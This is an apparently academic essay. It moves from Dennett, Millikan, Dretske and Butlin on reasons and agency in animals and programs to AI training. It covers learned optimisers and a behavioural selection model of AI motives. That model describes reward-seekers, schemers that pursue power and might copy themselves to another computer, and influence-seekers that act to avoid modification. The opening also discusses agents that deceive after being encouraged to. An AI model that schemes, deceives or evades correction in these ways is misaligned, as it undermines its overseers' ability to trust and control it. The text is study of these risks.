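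The same problem affects the claim that some agents deceive themselves. After being encouraged to deceive, the Gemini and Qwen agents failed to acknowledge about 30% of the statements the auditor had marked as deceptive. Ying and colleagues think the agents were rationalising because their safety training conflicted with the aim of winning. But the instructions now presented such tactics as legitimate, which may have changed how the agents used the word "deception" without changing what they represented about the facts.

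An experimenter could test whether an agent's written reflections affect its behaviour by altering them. Suppose the notes recommend promising delivery in 14 days when the work takes 21. The experimenter could delete that recommendation, or replace it with one to offer a lower price, and change nothing else. If the agent then stopped promising 14 days, the written plan was at least part of the cause. If it kept making the promise, the false date must have come from somewhere else, such as the client's stated deadline or a habit learned in training.

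## Whether behaviour can have reasons that nobody represents

A female *Photuris* firefly answers the flashes of a male of another species and eats him if he comes. Selection kept her flash because it brings her food. That would also be a good reason for her to flash, but neither she nor anyone else need ever have thought of it. Daniel Dennett uses the term *free-floating rationale* for a reason that explains a trait even though no mind ever had it.

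Dennett's example is a bird that nests on the ground. When a predator comes close, the bird flutters off as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it away from the chicks. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, quotes the reasoning that Dennett wrote for the bird. The predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would chase the bird only if it expected a catch, and it would expect one if the bird seemed unable to fly, so the bird should feign a broken wing. Dennett does not believe that any bird reasons like this. The display evolved because it deceives predators. Dennett says that "Mother Nature" recognised that it would, but explains that he means nobody recognised it.

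### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its make-up. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as it should, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs, desires and good sense, and work out what it ought to do. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot calculate its voltages and probably hasn't read its code, but can predict a good deal by assuming that it knows the position and wants to win.

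The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) questions whether treating a chess computer as a rational opponent is always the best way to play against it. It suggests that thinking of the computer as something designed to simulate a chess player may be more productive. This suggestion has some merit when the program looks only two moves ahead. A sensible opponent would avoid a trap that takes more than two moves to work, but anyone who knows the program's design can predict that it will fall into the trap.

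On Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance, and with much less effort than by taking the other stances. This excludes many things, including oxygen atoms. As von Bülow points out, we can use chemistry to predict what an oxygen atom will do about as easily without saying that it wants to complete its electron shell.

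### The wasp that repeated itself

The intentional stance can also fail when someone interferes with an animal's routine. The standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again, although she has only just looked. One wasp did this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

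In a well-known anecdote, a wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside, and checks again each time an experimenter moves the cricket. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the visit forty times. He also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few trials. Around 1900 George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she broke the routine after four, four and seven repetitions. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. A likely source for his account describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result.

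The largest test described in Keijzer's history is one Jane Brockmann published in 1985. She moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner noted that some wasps go inside to turn round. So the visit may be more than an inspection, and the story may give the wrong rationale for it. Free-floating rationales generally carry this risk, because nobody can ask the animal, and a reason that seems obvious to a human observer may have had nothing to do with why the behaviour evolved.

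Other digger wasps do inspect their nests. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* (Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues, 2026) describes a species in which a female can look after nine burrows at once, each at a different stage. She opens a burrow two or three days after laying an egg there. If the larva is healthy she brings more caterpillars, if the egg hasn't hatched she waits, and if parasites have got in she abandons the nest. When the researchers offered females a paralysed caterpillar, whether they accepted it depended strongly on what they had learned from the inspection. A wasp like this stores information about her nests and uses it later, so her behaviour is more than a chain of reflexes, but she may still have no representation of what the inspections are for.

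### Learning as selection within a lifetime

Dennett thinks reasons can shape an individual's behaviour much as they shape a species. *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. Valéry meant two parts of one person. But if the part that chooses is itself intelligent, we have explained one intelligence by assuming another.

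The law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1905, avoids this circle. Animals repeat actions that had good results and drop those that didn't, and nothing inside them has to understand why an action worked. Natural selection likewise needs no designer. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, summarises Dennett as concluding that every adaptive improvement must ultimately depend on some process of generating and testing.

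Dennett later arranged such processes in a tower of four levels. *Darwinian* creatures adapt only through natural selection. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error. *Popperian* creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test possible actions internally and reject bad ones before acting. *Gregorian* creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered. Barnyard grass is Darwinian, a pricing program that learns a table is Skinnerian, and a chess program that searches ahead is roughly Popperian.

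Godfrey-Smith finds the tower too simple. Pavlov's dogs didn't need to try anything out to learn that a bell predicted food. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this kind of association, and the ability seems to be more widespread among animals than learning by reward. A 2013 survey he draws on found reports of reward learning in bees and crabs, for instance, but none in wasps.

In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel questions whether the results of past behaviour change an animal's policy at all. An animal might instead have a fixed policy that uses current information about how much food each place yields. It could then switch between places as abruptly as the yields changed, whereas an animal that finds its policy by trial and error has to adjust slowly.

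These doubts are a stronger objection to treating all learning as selection within a lifetime than to the claim that learning ultimately depends on natural selection. Something must still have produced the worm's capacity to associate or Gallistel's fixed policy, and natural selection is the obvious candidate.

### Real and as-if intentionality

John Searle objects that describing something as having beliefs and desires can be useful even if it has no mind. He distinguishes real *intentionality*, the property beliefs and desires have of being about something, from cases where we only speak as if it were present. A thirsty person has a desire for water, while people who call a dry lawn thirsty are only describing it as if it had one. If as-if cases counted, Searle argues, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

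Dennett can answer the water example, because physics predicts what the water does without mentioning any attempt. A harder objection to dismiss is that whether a creature wants something should depend on the creature, not on how observers predict its behaviour. Even sympathetic readers have had this worry. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses the criticism that Dennett bases intentionality on a stance people are free to adopt or not.

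Bennett looked for a test that would not depend on a stance. Suppose an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and turns over stones in a third, and the three situations have nothing in common except that what the animal does in each tends to get it food. Bennett suggests that we may then say, literally, that the animal is seeking food.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that one theorist will call something a unifying concept and another will call the same thing shorthand for a list of reflexes. He holds that all intentional systems only approximate an ideal, some better than others, and that there are no "real" ones to contrast with the as-if ones. He compares them to bearings, which vary in quality but are never frictionless. He includes human engineers in this, since some are brilliant and others adopt whichever solution occurs to them.

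He is probably right that there is no sharp threshold. But two systems can differ internally even when it is convenient to ignore the difference and take the intentional stance towards both. The stance yields the same predictions for both of the noughts and crosses programs described earlier, but only the one that searches compares possible results before it moves.

Searle also holds that human thoughts have meaning in their own right, while a computer's symbols get theirs from the people who use them. Dennett answers that humans are products of design too, because natural selection built them to preserve their genes, so human intentionality is as derivative as a robot's. Von Bülow agrees that human intentionality came from natural selection, but thinks natural selection need not itself have been about anything. If so, intentionality can first appear in human minds and still have an evolutionary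 explanation.

### What a trait was selected for

If reasons come from selection, there has to be a fact about which traits selection favoured. Suppose all the green-stemmed weeds in a paddy also happen to have thick roots. Weeding makes both traits more common. Elliott Sober would say that there was selection *of* thick-rooted plants but selection *for* green stems, because only the stems affected which plants the farmers pulled up.

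He illustrated the distinction with a child's toy that sorts balls through holes of different widths. In Jerry Fodor's version, a filter has round holes, all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles get through, but the filter sorts for shape, so a round green marble would also have passed if there had been one.

Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini reject the distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). When two traits always occur together, the same creatures survive whichever trait was responsible. A breeder can still choose plants for their stems and not their roots, because a breeder can think of one without the other, which natural selection can't do. A general law about which traits succeed might identify the responsible trait instead, but Fodor doubts that such laws exist, since a trait that helps in one setting may be harmful in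 another.

Sober (2010) defends the distinction against this attack by treating it as causal. *From Toys to Games* also distinguishes a trait that contributes to the difference in fitness from one that is only correlated with it. The edge of a round hole stops square marbles because of their shape, and their colour makes no difference, even if nobody ever makes a green round marble. This claim requires at most a law about this filter, not one about all filters.

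This seems the right answer for stems and roots, which can affect a plant's survival separately. How it helps is less clear when two descriptions fit the same causal chain. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in its pond nearly all of these are flies. Selection might have favoured detecting flies, or food, or small dark moving things. Artiga (2011) calls this the indeterminacy problem in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The usual reply relies on Sober's distinction, but Goode and Griffiths attacked that use of it.

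Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's second argument is that Skinner's theory of learning and Darwin's theory of evolution are virtually identical, so they ask why people who have given up the first still accept the second. *It Got Eaten*, a review in the London Review of Books, compares what they hope to do to Darwin's theory with what Noam Chomsky's criticism did to Skinner's. But even if the two theories have the same form, one can fail without the other. Skinner's account was inadequate because reward explains too little of what people learn, especially language. This fact about human learning has no bearing on how rice weeds came to have green stems.

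### Does Mother Nature have beliefs?

Dennett and Fodor agree that "selection for" involves something like a mind. Fodor concludes that there is no such thing as "selection for". Dennett thinks that biologists have to talk about what Mother Nature had in mind, and that there is nothing wrong with talking this way.

Von Bülow argues that attributing beliefs and desires to Mother Nature explains nothing. We need beliefs to explain what people do because beliefs can be false. If a driver who wants to stop presses the clutch, the action makes sense only if she mistook the clutch for the brake. Suppose that Mother Nature "wants" animals to reproduce and "believes" that good eyesight will help. Over many generations, good eyesight spreads if and only if it does help. Saying that she chose it because she believed it was better therefore means only that it spread because it was better, so the belief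 adds nothing to the explanation.

A worse variant does sometimes survive selection in a small population, but chance explains that, and calling it a false belief of Mother Nature's adds nothing. Attributing desires to her works little better, because a single agent would have to want predators to get better at catching their prey and the prey to get better at escaping.

Von Bülow proposes replacing the intentional stance with a *selection stance*, which assumes only that a process keeps favouring more of some quality and makes progress in the long run. This applies equally to genetic algorithms, immune systems and learning by reward. He admits that we can't use it to work out what is good for what. To understand why feigning a broken wing works, we have to consider how a predator will interpret it, but this means taking the intentional stance towards the predator, not towards natural selection.

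In a 1993 reply to earlier critics, Dennett argues that biology and psychology use one kind of explanation, and that the apparent differences come from time scale and idealisation. This is plausible for reasons, since the bird's display has a point that we can state without supposing that anybody appreciated it. But it is not plausible for beliefs, because a planner can act on a prediction that turns out to be wrong, while selection makes no predictions. We can therefore accept free-floating rationales, or reasons that nobody represents, without thinking of selection as Mother Nature, an agent with beliefs.

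In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. Treating an organism as an agent can be justified if its traits work together towards a single overall goal, such as reproducing, though conflict among its genes can undermine this.

Treating natural selection as an agent is harder to defend than treating an organism as one. In the hawk–dove game, selection leaves every animal worse off than the doves were at the start, which would be a bad choice for an agent that wanted fitter animals. Even treating an organism as an agent concerns how its traits fit together, and does not show that the organism represents a goal.

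### Purposes that come from a history

Ruth Millikan takes a position between Dennett's and Searle's, holding that some creatures really do represent things because of their history of selection. Roughly, an inner state represents whatever had to be true for responses to that state to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve them. When a male firefly sees the right flash, a state of his nervous system sends him towards it. That state represents a mate, because approaching such flashes helped his ancestors reproduce when a mate was there. If a *Photuris* female produced the flash, the state is false.

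A firefly can therefore be wrong about something without having a plan or knowing why he approaches flashes. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* sets out how Millikan differs from Dennett, who thinks we understand even design by interpreting it from the intentional stance, so there is always some freedom in how to read it. For Millikan, design comes first and beliefs are among its products. She accepts that what a trait was selected for can be vague, but thinks the vagueness is local and usually has narrow limits.

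Fred Dretske asks for more, because he wants to know when a creature's own thought explains what it does. His example, in the account by Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and the state comes to trigger pecking. Dretske's conditions for action are that

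- an internal state is correlated with some feature of the surroundings,
- the system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state, and
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

The state then causes pecking partly because of what it indicates. Dretske is willing to say that the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it and acts on that thought.

Dennett objects that evolution or an engineer could have set up the same connection, so it is unclear why learning should be essential. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as acting on thoughts, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin considers this answer simple but unsatisfying.

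Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does. This requires the mechanism behind its actions to be its own, which it becomes through learning. Räz's example is a small program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow whose meaning the program doesn't know. The program has no representation of reasons or intentions, but it learns to move the right way because successful moves change the probabilities in its network.

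### A revision for machine learning

Butlin agrees that learning is required but shows that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, people supplied the correct label for each picture, and the training process adjusted the network to make that label more likely. Patterns inside the network came to be correlated with pandas, and the network learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it is hard to see what goal it is pursuing.

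In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. When a program learns an Atari game, every move changes the screen it faces next. A move may score nothing but lead to a place where points are available. Q-learning takes later rewards into account, so the program learns to make that move because of where it leads. Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to such effects and promotes reward over a whole series of moves.

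On this account, whether a system is an agent depends more on its history than on its present behaviour. A second network trained to copy the Atari player's moves would not be an agent, even if it played identically. The original network remains an agent after its training ends. A chess program that plans with rules supplied by a programmer is not an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything.

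Butlin accepts that, on this account, a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. But the replica would book holidays and avoid traps as well as the original, and would apparently do so by thinking ahead. So a learning history does not determine whether a system plans, though it may determine whose purposes the system serves. Butlin says the account isn't meant to describe what it is to have a goal in mind, or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

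### Intention without planning

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that even a learner without a world model can have intentions. It starts from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, in which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. In a trained program, the reward could take the place of the desire, and a policy shaped by experience could take the place of the belief.

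They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, since the program cannot predict the effects of its action. So they turn to another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. A program that stores expected rewards has something comparable to disappointment. In the earlier pricing example, the table's entry for a price cut fell when the cut turned out to be worth less than estimated.

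Part of their motive is legal. Competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive rivals out of business, and fraud also depends on intent, so if programs can't have intentions, parts of the law will not apply to them. That is a good reason to want a workable definition of intention, but it isn't evidence that programs have intentions in the ordinary sense.

The comparison with human habits helps less than Ashton and Franklin suggest. They point out that people do many things intentionally without deliberating. But on the account they cite, by Markus Schlosser, a habitual action is intentional only if the person had a relevant conscious intention at some point. Someone who drives to work without thinking meets this condition because they once decided to take the job, but a pricing program never made such a decision.

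The test of failure also covers only part of the behaviour. Low profit may count as failure for the program, but this does not settle whether it intended to punish its rival as a means to profit. Ashton and Franklin say that finding out what such a program intends requires causal analysis from outside, using its training environment. They suggest that it may have intentions only when we consider it together with that environment. Once training stops, the table no longer changes, even after a disappointing result. The program has no intentions by Bratman's stricter standard.

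### Four cases compared

The table below applies these writers' views to four cases. It does not report their own verdicts, because none of them discusses all four. For each case, the question is whether the system itself has a reason, goal or intention. The pricing program learned its table of action values by Q-learning, and the chess program searches with rules and scores that a programmer supplied.

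| | Mimic weed | Digger wasp's routine | Pricing program | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Only a free-floating reason | To a degree, until the routine misfires | To a degree | Yes, it wants to win |
| Searle | As-if | As-if, unless wasps have minds | As-if | As-if |
| Millikan | The stem has a purpose but represents nothing | Some states represent things | Perhaps, through learning | Perhaps, through its designers |
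| Dretske | No | No, if the routine is innate | Yes, on his stated conditions | No |
| Butlin | No | No, if the routine is innate | Yes | No |
| Ashton and Franklin | No, it has no reward | Unclear | Yes, it can intend profit | Yes, it can intend to win |

Nobody listed in the table thinks that the weed acts for a reason of its own, but they could all accept that its green stem serves a purpose, unlike the colour of a pebble.

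The wasp is the hardest case, partly because the facts are in doubt. If a female who departs from the routine on her fifth trip does so because she learned something from the first four, that action might meet Dretske's conditions even though the routine doesn't. If she goes inside only to turn round, the repetition shows little about whether she remembers having looked.

The pricing program, which learned its behaviour but does not plan, fits Dretske's and Butlin's conditions better than the chess program, which plans but did not learn. Those conditions concern where a system's purposes came from, whereas planning depends on what the system does before it acts. AlphaZero both learned and searches ahead, so it meets the conditions and also plans.

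## When selection produces systems that plan

A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching ahead plays identically to one that looks up the same moves in a table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table of every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. For an hour it would seem as intelligent as anyone. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because any cleverness it showed came from the people who wrote the conversations.

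Nobody could build this machine. If the person had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 points, the table would need replies to 10⁶⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument still works, because a machine that is possible in principle is enough to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. But selection can only keep systems that exist, so it could not produce a table this large.

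The same limiting case applies to trained AI systems. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on reinforcement learning, points out that a system could earn high reward without representing reward. In the extreme, it would just memorise good actions for every training environment.

### What a table costs

Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 10,000 junctions, and its owner may send it to any of 1,000 addresses. A table that gives the correct turn at every junction for every address has 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million entries. The robot could instead store a map of where each of four moves leads from each junction, which needs 40,000 entries, but it would have to search the map for a route before setting out.

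| Number of addresses | Entries in the table | Entries in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 40,000 |

For a robot that always goes to the same address, a table of which way to turn at each junction is smaller than a map and quicker to use. A route with 50 junctions takes 50 look-ups, whereas a search might go through most of the map before the robot moves. Narrow tasks therefore favour habits. Urgent tasks do too, because planning takes time. Someone who touched a hot pan would get burnt if they compared the likely results of moving and not moving before pulling away.

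The map's advantage over the table grows as the task becomes more varied, and it is greatest when something changes. If roadworks close a street, two entries in the map are wrong, one for each direction. Once the robot has corrected them, its next search will find a way round. In the table, every entry that sends the robot down that street is wrong, and a robot that learned each entry separately by trial and error would have to encounter the roadworks once for every affected address. A new address would need 10,000 new entries in the table and none in the map.

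A trained network can also learn a short rule instead of a table or a map. If the streets form a regular grid, "take any street that leads closer to the address" works from every junction. Variety favours planning only where no short rule covers the cases, as in a town with a river and one-way streets.

Training's success in finding the map depends on whether partial success is rewarded, as in the search for the right setting of 20 switches. The map's smaller size is not enough. A map of a few streets might already save the robot some wrong turnings, so training could build up a map gradually. But a complete map and a procedure for searching it are useless without each other.

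### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of training that produces a planner. It calls a system an *optimiser* if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle and does so reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

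A trained system that meets the definition is a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. The objective that guides its own search can differ from the one that guides its training. Human beings are the usual example. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced people who plan careers and use contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimisers for much the same reasons that favour the map. A system that searches can handle situations that did not occur in training, and a search procedure may be a compact way to represent a complicated policy. A training process that penalises long calculations makes learned optimisers less likely.

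The main objection to the 2019 definition of an optimiser is that it leaves out powerful controllers, which Demski describes as systems that follow a single path and cannot go back. Suppose a network learns to copy a strong chess program and picks each move without considering alternatives. It might beat nearly everyone it plays, but it wouldn't count as an optimiser, while a program that searches two moves ahead and loses to most club players would. Anyone concerned with what a system can bring about will find this backwards.

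The definition may also be too broad. The pricing program described earlier looks through 15 table entries, each an estimate of future reward, and picks the highest. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a search for the option that scores best on a stored measure. But a plan requires a world model as well as a search, and the program does not predict what its rival will do.

The distinction between learned optimisers and equally strong controllers still matters when the task changes. If chess were changed to let pawns move backwards, the searching program would need one rule altered, but the copying network would keep choosing moves suited to the old game until somebody retrained it.

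### What general competence requires

Control theorists have known for decades that a system with a model of its surroundings can behave optimally. It is harder to show that a capable system *must* have one. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 seemed to show this, but in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) objects that the theorem's notion of a model can be trivial. On a simple task, an agent may succeed by always taking the same action.

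Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- the agent can observe the complete state of its environment,
- its policy is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same circumstances,
- it accepts goals from a sufficiently rich family of tasks that take several steps, and
- on every one of those goals, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best chance that any agent could have.

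The agent's policy therefore contains a good estimate of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The estimate has to be more accurate if the agent is more reliable or the goals are longer.

The proof relies on inferring what an agent expects from its choices. Suppose a lift works on 70% of the robot's attempts to use it. An experimenter tells the robot to make ten attempts and to predict whether the lift will work more than *k* times. The robot indicates its prediction by turning left or right at the start, and succeeds if the prediction is correct. When *k* is 6, "more than *k*" is correct 65% of the time. When *k* is 7, it is correct only 38% of the time. A robot that chooses well will therefore switch from "more than *k*" to "*k* or fewer" between 6 and 7, and the experimenter can infer that the lift works about 70% of the time without opening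 the robot up. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be more precise. A less competent robot might switch too early or too late, which would make the estimate less accurate.

These assumptions are demanding, since real agents often see only part of their surroundings and hardly any do well on every goal. Nayebi extends the result to agents that act partly at random, have incomplete information and do badly on some goals, provided their average shortfall across a set of diagnostic tasks is small. In this version, the agent bets on whether an outcome will follow a sequence of actions. If the robot passed an out-of-order sign for the lift, and the corridor now looks the same as on any other day, it can bet well only if it has kept some record of the sign. But two different hidden mechanisms may produce exactly the same observations, so even a very good agent need not have worked out the true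 one. It only has to retain what helps it predict consequences it can observe.

Neither theorem covers an agent that only has to achieve immediate results, such as the thermostat in Nayebi's example. More generally, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes between states if its goals never require it to. Even impressive performance on one narrow task is weak evidence of a world model.

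### Why a world model is not yet an intention

The theorem concerns what information a policy contains, not how the agent uses it. Suppose the robot's table covered every junction as a destination. The entry for getting from one junction to a neighbouring one would be the move that leads there, so an observer could reconstruct the whole map from the table. In that sense the table would contain a world model, but the robot would still look up one entry at a time and never compare routes. With an enormous table covering all the goals in the theorem, the robot would satisfy Richens and colleagues' conditions without planning.

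In practice, systems that can handle very many goals have no room for such a table and must store the information more compactly. This makes them more likely to have something like a usable map, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. Experiments on a particular network are needed to find out whether it predicts and compares outcomes.

To plan, a system also needs a goal. In the theorem, the goal comes from outside the system, just as a person enters the destination in a satellite navigation device. The device then plans by comparing routes on its map. A weather forecasting program has a far richer world model, but it doesn't plan, because it never uses the model to choose an action.

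A system that represents its own goal might still lack an intention if, like the simple chess program, it is not committed to its plans. Nayebi shows that an agent may have to keep some internal states for a long time to do well on a mixture of tasks. For example, an animal that has lost sight of a predator may carry an estimate of the danger that affects both where it looks for food and how it goes home. This estimate persists and guides behaviour, as an intention does, but it does not settle what the animal will do about the danger.

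### Different motives with the same reward

Even if training produces a system that plans, the reward doesn't determine what the system plans to achieve. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain why in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), which compares theories about what future AI systems will want.

Mallen and Shlegeris take the unit of selection to be the *cognitive pattern*, meaning any computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. For example, one circuit in a cleaning robot might trigger a grabbing movement whenever there is rubbish in the middle of the camera's view. If grabbing earns reward, training gives this circuit more influence. They judge a pattern's fitness by asking what actions it would lead to, and how much influence those actions would cause it to have after training, when people are using the system.

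Their example is a coding system whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second program that rates the code. Suppose there are ten tests, and one is faulty because it expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A system whose only goal was to write correct code would pass nine. The systems in the table below would all pass ten, for different reasons.

| | Why it passes the faulty test | What it may do once in use |
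|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Passing the test raises its reward | Look for whatever would earn reward there |
| Schemer | High reward leads to release, which helps with some later aim | Try to gain lasting power |
| Mixture of narrow drives | One drive is to produce whatever a test expects | Depends on the drives, and may be much the same as in training |

Reward-seekers belong to a wider group that Mallen and Shlegeris call *fitness-seekers*, which pursue selection itself or something that closely causes it. One alternative is an "influence-seeker", which wants to keep its influence over how the system behaves in use. If developers offered a high reward for doing something harmful and really gave it, a reward-seeker would accept, but an influence-seeker would refuse because accepting would prompt the developers to change it before release.

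A *schemer* wants a consequence of being selected. For example, a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run also wants power, so it wants people to start using it. It seeks reward only as a means to this end. It might give up some reward for a better route to the paperclips, such as copying itself to another computer. It might also misjudge such a choice and get trained away.

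Mixtures of drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "kludges", need not have an overall aim. One drive might operate only in coding tasks and another only in conversation. Some drives may not concern results, such as a rule that every opening bracket needs a closing one. If training uses only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each kind could be enough to earn the maximum reward.

Whether a motive is fit can also depend on what the system can do. If a system wants a high reward figure in its log files and can raise the figure only by passing tests, training will strengthen that motive. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the editing will not strengthen the motive.

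Under the replicator equation, two types that earn the same payoff stay in the same ratio, even if both are gaining on the rest of the population. By the same reasoning, a motive that starts ten times as likely as another remains ten times as likely if both earn full reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends both on how likely each hypothesis was beforehand and on how well it fits the evidence. They use the word "prior" broadly, for everything other than the reward that affects the outcome.

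The priors they list favour different motives. One general motive that works everywhere may take fewer of a network's parameters to represent than hundreds of separate drives, so a prior towards simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers. Speed favours separate drives, because a ready-made response takes less calculation. It also favours a reward-seeker over a schemer, which has to work out each time that making paperclips requires power, that gaining power requires being released, and that being released requires getting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that avoids this kind of unnecessary reasoning, and adds that other kinds of fitness-seeking share the advantage.

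A schemer in training may never do anything but earn reward. Its other aims would then go unused and might fade, leaving a system that only seeks reward. However, many different long-term aims would lead a system to scheme, so counting possible motives favours schemers. This argument is weak by itself, because training doesn't pick a motive at random from all the possible ones.

Training on new kinds of task favours general motives. A system has no drive made for a kind of task it has never met, but if it works out what would earn reward and does it, training strengthens the general motive that led it to try. Language models learn from ordinary text in a comparable way. A general pattern helps with many passages, so training reinforces it more often than the memory of any one passage.

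Actual systems fall well short of the maximum reward. Many current systems finish training without exploiting reward flaws that would have raised their scores, because they never tried to, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. Developers also test a system before they release it and may retrain it if they dislike the results. A pure reward-seeker that accepted the offer described above would then be less fit than you would expect from its reward. The model also leaves out the possibility that a capable system might reflect on its motives and revise them.

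Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" in this model to predict a system's choices, without claiming that any part of the system works like a belief or a desire. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. A "reward-seeker" in their sense may or may not contain a representation of a goal, so the model predicts which kinds of behaviour will survive training but doesn't show whether plans produce them.

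### When reward-seeking displaces local skills

*Physics of RL* turns part of this argument into equations. It divides a system's attempts at a task into two kinds, those in which the system reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not. Let *p* be the proportion of attempts that involve such reasoning, *R* the average reward from them and *L* the average reward from the rest. The system's expected reward is then

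*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

In the essay, *L* is the "local skill", so named because it comes from rules of thumb that help in one environment and may not carry over to others. The difference *R* − *L* is the "skill gap". During training, *p* rises when the gap is positive and falls when it is negative. Both skills also improve, and each improves faster when more attempts use it. Progress in one environment can carry over to similar ones.

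With only one environment, reward-seeking can become common in two ways. It may start with an advantage over the local skill and spread before that skill catches up, or it may start without an advantage but improve fast enough to gain one soon. Otherwise, the local skill becomes equally effective before reward-seeking can spread. Attempts that use either one then receive the same reward, and reward-seeking stays rare.

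More environments change the outcome if reward-seeking carries over better than local skills do. The essay represents *p* by one adjustable number, the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). Plain gradient ascent on expected reward would change that number at a rate of

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*R* − *L*).

As with Cross's rule, the change is very slow when *p* is small.

Suppose the system starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts, with a skill gap of 0.2 that shrinks steadily to zero over ten units of time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that reward-seeking carries over fully between environments and local skills don't carry over at all. Every environment then increases how often the system reasons about reward, while each local skill has to develop separately.

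| Number of environments | Attempts that involve reward-seeking after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 120 | 89% |

In this invented case, reward-seeking takes 109 environments to reach half of all attempts. If its starting probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take 1,013. *Physics of RL* calls this number the "critical diversity" and finds a similar pattern in its own simulations of up to 10,000 environments, where each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor. The pattern persists when the environments differ at random, as long as reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills do.

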